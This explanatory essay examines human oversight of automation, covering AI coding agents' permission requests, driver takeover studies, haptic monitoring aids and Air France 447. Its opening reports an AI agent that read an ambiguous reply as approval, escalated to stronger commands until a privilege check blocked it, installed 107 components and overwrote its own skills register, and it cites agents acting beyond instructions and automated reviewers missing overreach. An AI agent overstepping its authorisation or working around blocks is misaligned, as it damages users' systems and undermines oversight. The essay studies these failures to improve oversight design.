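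Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", which they used as a filler meaning "keep talking" when mixing Spanish and English. The agent answered that it would install the tool with the researcher's approval, and began at once.

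The agent restated what it was about to do but left no time for an objection. When a command failed, it tried a more powerful one, until the system blocked a command that needed administrator rights. After 12 minutes the researcher noticed, asked what it was installing and told it to stop, which it did. By then it had installed 107 components and overwritten the register of its own skills. The reviewing agent found one unauthorised package 18 hours later, but only an investigation days afterwards found the rest of the damage.

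This is a single case, and the laboratory had given the agent unrestricted access and conflicting instructions to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Still, "fine" would be just as ambiguous in many ordinary conversations. After an agent has described a problem and three possible repairs, "fine" could mean that the person understands, accepts the last repair, or wants the agent to stop talking. An agent can safely treat "fine" as approval only when it has just proposed one specific action and is waiting for an answer.

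Broad instructions cause similar trouble. One user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic built an automated check that blocks such actions and treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. The check still let through 17% of 52 real actions where the agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which agents went beyond what a plain-language instruction allowed. These cases show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

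Refusals are also ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. When a person refuses a request, the agent usually tries another way to reach the same goal. That is helpful if the person objected only to the method, but feels like overreach if they objected to the goal. A person can't show which they meant by pressing a "no" button, but can by saying something like "don't publish this anywhere". This seems to be one of conversation's clearest advantages, provided that the software turns the sentence into a rule the agent can't ignore, which didn't happen with "stand down" in the laboratory.

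### Twelve words take 4.8 seconds

A 12-word warning such as "The left lane is closed ahead, so please steer right and brake" takes 4.8 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. With the usual budget of 7 seconds for taking over, as in the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the driver would have 2.2 seconds left when the warning ended. At 120 km/h, the car would by then have covered 160 of the available 233 metres.

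Drivers can act before the sentence ends, so word order matters. In the example, the closed lane comes up after 2 seconds and "brake" comes at the end. "Brake, steer right" takes 1.2 seconds, but it gives no reason and is useful only if the car has detected that the right-hand lane is free. The spoken request in *When Context Dominates* (2026), another simulator study, begins with "Please take control of the vehicle and continue", which takes 3.2 seconds and doesn't tell the driver what is wrong.

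Asking a question takes even longer. "Why are we slowing down?" takes 2 seconds to say, and with a half-second pause and a 12-word answer, the exchange lasts 7.3 seconds, which is longer than the time budget. A driver notified one kilometre ahead has 30 seconds, enough for four such exchanges, so speech suits planning much better than emergencies.

How much explanation people need also depends on their experience. Li and colleagues argue that people who know a task well can infer what a machine intends from small cues, while those who don't know it need to hear its reasons and plans. A driver on a familiar commute probably needs no explanation when the car moves over before the usual exit.

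Operators of autonomous ships usually have more time to talk with the system, but not always when it matters. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose that the system should estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains and when. They also recommend displays that show the collision-avoidance rule behind a manoeuvre. An operator on shore could check such a display against the chart without having to ask the system, which would help most when there is no time for a conversation.

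### Talking while driving

Speech leaves the eyes free, and engineers have wanted it in cars for decades. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2001 IBM developed an "Artificial Passenger" that told jokes and changed the radio station to keep drivers awake. But talking also takes attention. Recarte and Nunes found in 2000 that tasks involving words and memory can interfere with the visual processing that driving requires.

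A spoken explanation interferes most directly with other tasks that use language, so a Level 3 driver who is on the phone or writing a message has to neglect either that task or the explanation. The driver also has to remember the beginning of a spoken explanation until it ends, but can reread a written one.

Conversation may help someone who has too little to do. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen had people drive for 80 to 90 minutes. Those who did a verbal task only during the last part kept to their lane better, although everyone reported feeling less engaged by then. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) applies this idea to Level 3 automation, using a language model that chats with drivers to counter passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from monotony. It reports how drivers perceived the chats. Some valued safety most, while others wanted entertainment or company. These findings are useful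 for designing an assistant that people will keep switched on, but they don't show whether drivers would notice an error by the car.

Bond and colleagues measured how 40 people drove in a moving simulator with an assistant based on ChatGPT, with one that used fixed scripts, and with none. Their speed and steering were steadiest with ChatGPT, and they strayed least within the lane. They also preferred the ChatGPT assistant to the scripted one, found it more competent and trusted it more on an emotional level.

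The steadier driving is encouraging, since chatting could easily have made people drive worse. But they were steering the car themselves, with no automation to overrule, and the experiment didn't test how they would respond to bad advice. A driver who trusts a friendly assistant more will presumably follow its advice more readily, whether the advice is good or bad. Bond and colleagues cite earlier findings that people often don't perform best with the interfaces they prefer.

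### Mistakes that look finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when an assistant is wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six small tasks with a coding agent. They could read, change and run its code, and ask it as many questions as they liked. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case.

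People repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, although the instructions had warned them that the check covered only basic functions. After 34 of the 43 misses with a valid rating (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident after missing a defect as after repairing it.

Being able to talk to the agent was evidently not enough. People had to suspect a problem before they could ask a useful question, and the finished code and passed check gave them little reason to suspect one. In earlier interviews by the same team, one person said that even a long conversation with an AI could be mindless if they mostly answered "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". The number of messages is therefore a poor sign of how carefully someone is supervising.

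Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they repaired the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so this doesn't prove that slowing people down would help.

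### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can reduce automation bias if it gives people something to check. If a car says "I'm slowing down because the limit is 60", the driver can look for the sign. "I'm slowing down for safety" sounds equally reasonable whether the car is right or wrong, so it can only make the driver more willing to accept what the car does. By this reasoning, a fluent language model could increase automation bias, since it can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

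The software studies fit this view, though they don't test it directly. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. The diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may look at more things. By contrast, Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. They would have been wrong in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where the silent defects passed the check.

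The format of an explanation should match what people need to check. Speech suits a short reason or an answer to a question, while text suits details that people need to compare or reread. A line on a map is better than either for showing a planned path, because people don't have to picture the route. Two formats may help when there is time, since people in the pooled vehicle studies were slower but more accurate with both speech and text.

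Current software agents often tell people little about the actions they are asked to approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some display only "Allow this action?", while most show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run setup.py, where approval allows whatever code is in the file to run. A preview of which files will change would be easier to judge.

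A system's stated confidence helps people know when to overrule it only if that confidence is lower when the system is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong, and a person has time to check 25. If the assistant says "I'm not sure" about 15 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, the person can check those 25 and find 15 of the 20 errors. If it says this about 25 pieces at random, the person will find about five errors, no more than if they had picked 25 at random themselves. They will find fewer if "I'm sure" persuades them to check less of the advice than they otherwise would.

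The passed check in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had much the same effect as a system reporting high confidence. When the check failed, people readily recognised that the code was wrong. Every version included a check, so the experiment can't show how many people the false reassurance misled. Li and colleagues suggest presenting uncertainty in a way that helps people decide. Unlike "72% confident", the message "I can't tell whether the right lane is free" shows a driver where to look.

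### Making people think first

Some designers try to make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them for their own answer first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. A car might ask the driver which lane looks free before suggesting one, but only when there is plenty of time.

A visible mistake can have a similar effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, one person said that an AI's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The effect may wear off after a single success. In the experiment, people repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after adjusting for that.

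The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, people saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they repaired rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the increase. People's confidence hardly changed.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried having people decide in advance what an AI agent may do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven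 that went beyond the user's request. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The rules did not help. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that decided on every action approved 40%, and the group with the automatic reviewer approved 46%. Some of the difference arises because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and so were not asked about it. That can't explain much of the result for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask". Of these, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action.

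Perhaps people who had already set rules felt protected and looked less closely. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone. People in all three groups reported a high level of control, so people can feel in charge even when a design lets more unwanted actions through.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also approve, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

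Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks. At some point, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

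Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. But the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so real users could refuse dangerous commands three times as often and still approve most of them.

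| Experiment | What was wrong | Caught or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Yan, deciding on every action | Action beyond the request | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Yan, requests under the "ask" rule | Action beyond the request | 66 of 199 (33%) |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |

The results of the two experiments on permission requests differ partly because bad requests were more common in Yan's. They made up 39% of all actions in Yan's simulated day, so people had reason to check. Anthropic's testers met one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to real use. Yan also described each action in plain language, and some of the actions people hadn't requested were harmless. For example, most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may well have wanted it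 to.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with the low figures. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing the code can't replace reading the agent's requests for approval, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

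Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approvals either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely run into more problems.

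Many people stop answering permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review of the actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 they had approved a request that contained too little information.

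Their impatience is understandable, because the people in Yan's study who decided on every action needed about eight seconds for each. At that speed, 200 requests take 26 minutes, and some agents make hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than growing trust.

### How often should an agent ask?

People often know things the agent doesn't, such as which files a colleague still needs, and a request lets them use that knowledge before the agent acts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents did better together. In the chemical-plant experiment, the language model's plans were much worse when nobody checked them. In Yan's study, people who had to decide on all 18 actions stopped more of the unrequested ones than people who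 had set rules.

But each additional request for approval makes people less likely to read the next one. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, so the requests may give the least protection to people who delegate the most. Asking more often could then leave operators formally responsible for actions they never really considered.

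People may oversee an agent better by reviewing its plans than by approving single actions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People who reject a plan may just want a better one, so this doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. But a plan describes the goal and the approach in terms the user can judge, and it arrives before the agent has done the work. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). A good plan would reveal many of these problems. Only 34% intervened because of a risky command, which is what most permission requests are about.

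As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. According to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this as a sign that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to step in.

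A person can interrupt an agent only after it has started. The researcher in the laboratory incident interrupted only after 107 installations. A person therefore has to approve actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message, before the agent takes them. The agent could ask for approval only for these actions and for changes to the plan, and leave harmless steps to an automatic reviewer. Such a reviewer will miss some dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did, but a person is more likely to read each request when there are five a day than when there are 200.

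## How can one tell whether the operator is in charge?

A driver who avoids a crash may have been in charge or just lucky. To find out, a researcher has to check separately whether the driver knew what the car was doing, still had time to change it, and stepped in because the car was wrong. A checklist can confirm that a car has an override, but not that drivers use it in time. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future tests of human oversight will range from checklists to experiments in the actual setting, which take far more expertise.

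*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the problem down further. An overseer needs the right information, has to notice it and interpret it correctly, and must be able and willing to intervene. A workable action must also exist at that moment. Suppose a car hits a motorcyclist it failed to detect. The driver may have expected the car to brake, or may have tried to steer but found the wheel too stiff. Crash statistics would not distinguish the two cases, but a better display would help only in the first.

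### Questions or ratings?

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what people know. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions with right or wrong answers, such as where the nearest motorcycle is, whether it is gaining on the car and where it will be in five seconds. The drone pilots in the FleetScape experiment answered questions of this kind.

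The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people after the task how aware they felt. They rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The overall score is

$$\text{awareness} = \text{understanding} + \text{supply} - \text{demand}$$

Asking drivers to rate their own awareness is quick and works on a real road, but people can't account for what they missed. A driver who never saw a motorcycle may remember an easy drive, and so report that it demanded little and that they understood the situation well.

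*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies comparing SART ratings with SAGAT scores found no reliable correlation between them. SART ratings seem to vary with confidence and workload instead. Researchers using SAGAT found the difference they expected between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the recommended procedure. These percentages probably overstate how well SAGAT works, because experiments that find nothing often go unpublished and both figures come from a review by Endsley, who devised the technique. Even so, a wrong answer about the motorcycle is better evidence of lost awareness than a low SART rating.

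SAGAT has practical drawbacks. It requires freezing the task, which is impossible on a real motorway. Experimenters have to write new questions for each task, and a question about motorcycles may make people look out for motorcycles from then on. Trials also can't be very short, because the first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes in.

Good awareness doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. Looking in the right direction guarantees even less. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues in which drivers had heard about the system's limits and kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so they would have passed any check of gaze and hands. More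 than 30% still hit stationary objects, and 38% did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane.

### Was the intervention in time, and was it any good?

Takeover time is the usual measure of whether people can act soon enough, but researchers disagree about when to stop timing. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues) reviews 71 papers, in which steering end points range from 0.25 to 10 degrees. A driver who turns the wheel at 20 degrees a second takes about half a second to get from 0.25 to 10. That is more than the difference in takeover time between most good combinations of warning signals, so comparing times from two laboratories can be meaningless.

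Takeover time also leaves out everything after the first movement. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined two simulator experiments on city roads. Drivers needed eight to ten seconds to settle their speed and steering, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 110 to 140 metres. Their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to recover. In an earlier experiment that Gruden and colleagues cite, some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, and then did nothing more to prevent a collision.

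Researchers also measure the quality of a takeover in different ways. The most common measure in Cao and colleagues' review, used in 19 papers, was how much the car wandered in its lane. Seventeen papers reported the shortest time to collision, but only seven counted collisions. Lane wandering is easy to record on every drive, but a driver who stays in the lane can still hit a stopped lorry.

A silent failure comes without warning, so there is no takeover request from which to time the person's response. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* therefore classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Experimenters could use the same idea for drones or software agents, and measure how much of that time remained when the person's correction took effect.

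### 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong

Percentage correct can make an operator who does nothing look better than one who intervenes. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, an operator who accepts them all ends up with 950 right, or 95%. A more selective operator who corrects 30 of the errors but needlessly overrules 40 sound decisions ends up with 940 right, or 94%.

Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well people tell wrong decisions from sound ones and how readily they intervene. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. In the example, the selective operator overruled 60% of the wrong decisions and 4.2% of the sound ones. The measure of discrimination, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between these shares on a bell curve:

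$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.042) \approx 0.25 + 1.73 \approx 2.0$$

The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. Someone who overruled decisions at random would score about 0, however many they overruled, so a score of 2.0 is good.

If a missed error counts ten times as much as a needless override, accepting everything gives a weighted error total of 50 × 10 = 500. The selective operator's choices give 20 × 10 + 40 = 240. This operator could reduce the total a little further by intervening on weaker evidence, without getting better at spotting errors. The last column of the table shows the best result possible with the same *d′*.

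| | Accepts everything | Selective | Selective, but intervenes more readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 0 | 30 | 37 |
| Sound decisions overruled, out of 950 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Cost | 500 | 240 | 220 |

The way of working with the lowest total penalty also has the lowest percentage correct, but which one has the lowest penalty depends on how often the machine is wrong. If it made only five errors in 1,000 decisions, the selective operator would correct three of them and overrule about 42 sound decisions, for a penalty of 62, compared with 50 for accepting everything. As a machine improves, its operator therefore needs stronger evidence before stepping in, unless a missed error could kill someone and so should count for far more than ten times as much as overruling a sound decision.

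An experiment should report how often operators reject the system's correct actions as well as how often they catch its errors, since an operator who rejects everything catches every error. It should count an override as a correction only if it takes effect in time. It should also include enough errors per person, because with only five, one lucky guess raises the share a person catches by 20 percentage points.

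### The NASA-TLX workload scale

An operator may do all this well for an hour but not for a whole shift, so researchers also measure workload. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA describes as the gold standard for subjective workload. People rate six aspects of a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed.

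In the original version, people also compare the six aspects in pairs and choose which of the two matters more to their idea of workload. There are 15 pairs, and the weight of each aspect is the number of times they chose it. Suppose a driver gives these answers, with ratings out of 100:

| Aspect | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
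| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

The weighted average is 1,120 ÷ 15, or about 75. A plain average of the six ratings, known as Raw TLX, is only 60, partly because it includes the low rating for physical demand, which the weights remove. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, find problems with the original weighting. Hart, who developed the scale, looked at 29 comparisons of the two versions in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006). She concluded that "you can take your pick", because some comparisons found the raw version more sensitive, some less and some the same.

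No score marks the point where workload becomes too high. Ratings also depend on what people did just before, so a busy junction may seem easier after a busier one. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a quality check of questionnaires, reports that the original publication included a test of validity but no measure of reliability.

A low workload score can mean that the operator has stopped checking the machine and so has less to do. Hart points out that watching for rare events can be very tiring even when it looks undemanding. Workload ratings are therefore useful for comparing interfaces only alongside a measure of whether people caught the errors.

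### The Cranfield vest experiment

Wang and colleagues at Cranfield University tested whether a vibrating vest helps people monitor autonomous vehicles. Their 18 participants, nine women and nine men aged 24 to 35, were postgraduate students or research staff. They watched a simulated car surrounded by eight other vehicles, or a drone surrounded by 14 others at three heights. About ten seconds into each trial, a tone sounded and up to three of the others moved toward the monitored car or drone.

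People saw the hazards on three large screens showing four camera views, felt them through the vest with the screens off, or had both. In the ground task, a vibration on the back showed the direction of each hazard. In the aerial task, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether a drone was coming from above or below. Each person did 18 trials, three with each combination of task and interface, and could not steer anything. They pressed a key when ready, reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, and filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

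The table gives the average ratings. The components and workload are on ten-point scales, and overall awareness combines three questions on understanding, four on supply and three on demand.

| Task | Interface | Awareness | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Screens | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| | Vest | 23.69 | 3.46 | 4.56 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
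| | Both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 4.72 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Aerial | Screens | 15.98 | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| | Vest | 21.52 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| | Both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

Across the two tasks, people rated their awareness reliably higher with the vest alone (*g* = 0.77) or with the vest and screens together (*g* = 0.80) than with the screens alone. Both effects were fairly large. The aerial task was harder, with higher workload and lower awareness. The vest's advantage looks larger in the aerial task, but the difference between the tasks was not statistically reliable.

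In the aerial task, people rated their awareness 5.54 points higher with the vest alone, when they couldn't see the drones, than with the screens. Lower ratings of demand account for 3.27 of those points, better understanding for 1.95 and greater supply for 0.32. With the screens off, people waited for up to three vibrations instead of searching four camera views, so some of the gain in awareness may come from having less to keep track of.

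Higher ratings with the screens off can show that people felt less pressed and thought the vibrations gave them enough information, but not that they knew where the drones were. The reports after each trial could have shown whether they did, but Wang and colleagues give neither the accuracy of those reports nor the time people took to make them. Accuracy may not have been perfect, because training with the vest lasted eight to ten minutes and ended when people said they were confident, without a formal test. Earlier research also found that people recognise vibrations on the torso less accurately when they have to combine direction and height.

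A drone 50 metres away that approaches at 15 metres per second arrives in 3.3 seconds, and three one-second vibrations in a row take up nearly all of that time. But people in the experiment could take as long as they liked to answer. They also heard a tone before every hazard, so the experiment didn't test whether the vest gets anyone's attention.

Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness. Understanding, the component closest to knowing what is going on, was reliably higher with the vest and screens together than with the vest alone, and the vest alone was not reliably better than the screens. An operator would also need the screens to notice anything the vest failed to signal.

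The workload result is also weaker than it sounds. The study found no reliable difference between the interfaces, but by its own calculation it had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. In the aerial task, people rated workload 0.35 points higher with the vest and screens together than with the screens alone. The vest may therefore add a little work or none.

### Failures that nobody announces

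The vest signalled every real hazard. In actual use, a vest could signal only what the vehicle's sensors had detected, so it would stay still when the operator was most needed. The most informative tests therefore use silent failures, in which the system gives no warning.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed each of 48 drivers to six silent failures in a Level 2 simulator. A head-up display showed coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, both or neither. When the car failed to detect a pedestrian, the box was missing or the path ran through the person, and the car did not ask the driver to take over. The boxes raised self-rated awareness the most, while trust rose most with the planned path. The researchers' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness.

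This is a good way to test a display, because the driver can find the error only by comparing the display with the road. The higher trust is harder to interpret, since the car was about to hit someone. Each driver used one display, either by day or by night, so each combination had only about six people.

Six failures in one session is a lot, and failures came even more often in George and colleagues' steering experiment, where the system failed to detect a motorcyclist on each of eight automated drives of about 100 seconds. The instructions also warned people that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene. The experimenters varied the motorcyclist's position so that people couldn't learn when to expect trouble, but by the third drive people had little reason to doubt that it would come. The experiment can show how people correct a failing car, but not whether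 they would notice a failure after three months without one.

Repeating failures is useful because one steering response is a poor basis for estimating how a person usually responds. However, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people become practised when they meet the same few failures repeatedly. Researchers can get round this by analysing the first failure separately, but then each participant supplies only one result. If 30% of drivers crash in their first silent failure and a new interface cuts this to 15%, an experiment would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, so 18 or 48 people are far too few.

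A vibrating seat may get attention at first because it is new, but people may later stop noticing it or come to depend on it. The experimenter should therefore repeat the failure after weeks of ordinary use, and then take the aid away. If people then do worse than they did before they had it, and worse than others who went without it for the same period, the aid has probably reduced their skill or vigilance. Experimenters can't detect this if everyone keeps the aid to the end.

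### Simulators, small samples and results that are "not significant"

Researchers can stage a crash in a simulator because nobody gets hurt. But the lack of danger may make people careless, and being watched may make them unusually attentive. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a finding by Wintersberger and colleagues that drivers reacted faster in natural driving than in simulations. Simulator results are therefore more reliable for comparing interfaces than for estimating how many seconds a driver needs on the road.

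The participants are seldom typical operators either. They were 24 to 35 years old in the Cranfield experiment, 23 to 36 in George and colleagues' experiment, and 23 to 42 in the experiment with the head-up display. Age can affect eyesight, sensitivity to vibration and speed of response, so the results may not hold for many people who buy automated cars. Young engineers may also be quicker to understand an unfamiliar display.

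Small studies can easily miss real differences. In *Under pressure*, an experiment with a simulated automated car, six drivers resumed control after a silent failure of the turn signals and nine after an explicit failure. The difference was not significant. If we treat the 15 cases as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from half as many drivers taking over after the explicit failure to five times as many, so they don't show that a warning makes no difference.

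To show that two interfaces are equally good, the researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For workload, this might be half a point on a ten-point scale. If the confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, lies entirely within half a point of zero, the researcher can call the interfaces equivalent for practical purposes. If it extends further, the experiment hasn't settled the question.

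A perfect score in a small group is just as misleading. If all 18 participants stop a failing machine, the true share of operators who would not stop it could still be as high as 15%.

### A test plan

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a seat that vibrates when the car detects a hazard keeps Level 2 drivers in charge. The test drivers should have the same range of ages as the car's buyers and should be told only what an owner would be told about the car's limits.

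| Stage | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 240 drivers, half with the seat, drive for an hour in a simulator; the car misses one hazard and the seat stays still | Collisions, and time left when the correction took effect |
| Questions | Other drivers answer questions during several unannounced freezes | Correct answers about the active mode, the traffic and the car's next move |
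| Mixed signals | The car is mostly right; the seat sometimes misses a hazard or gives a false alarm | Corrections, needless overrides, *d′*, costs and NASA-TLX |
| Ordinary use | The drivers from the first stage use the car for two months, with or without the seat as before | Overrides, and how often people switch the seat off |
| Second failure | They return for another silent failure | Change since the first failure, compared between the groups |
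| Removal | Everyone drives without the seat and meets a different failure | Whether those who had the seat now do worse than those who never did |

The freezes need a separate group of drivers because the questions would tell people what to watch for. The first stage matters most, since drivers who have learned to wait for the vibration may do worse than drivers without the vibrating seat when the car misses something. Before that stage begins, the manufacturer should write down how many extra collisions or how much added workload would justify rejecting the design. A smaller trial on a test track, with soft targets instead of people and vehicles, could then check whether the simulator results hold in a real car.

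## What happens in real vehicles and aircraft, and what do the rules require?

After an accident, an aircraft's recorders can show which warnings came on, when, and how the pilots moved the controls, but investigators have to infer the pilots' beliefs from what the crew said and did. Accident reports are therefore better evidence of which signals reached the crew than of why the crew did or didn't act on them.

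### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The French investigation agency BEA describes the accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At 2:10:05 a.m. UTC the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier, so two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

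The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the loss of the speed readings, and everyone on board died. The crew had almost 40 times the usual time budget in driving experiments.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Sources differ on why the crew didn't act on it. Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought the warning was false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. In The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, Roger Rapoport, who wrote a book about the crash, suggests that a louder altitude alarm may have kept them from noticing the stall warning. If Rapoport is right, a stronger warning, or one delivered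 by vibration, would have helped. But a crew that disbelieves a warning needs something to check it against, such as a display of the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

The visual signals made matters worse. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display, shows pilots where to point the nose. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that BEA could explain most, but not all, of the copilot's nose-up inputs. If the copilot was following the bars, they were directing him to raise the nose when the stall warning required him to lower it.

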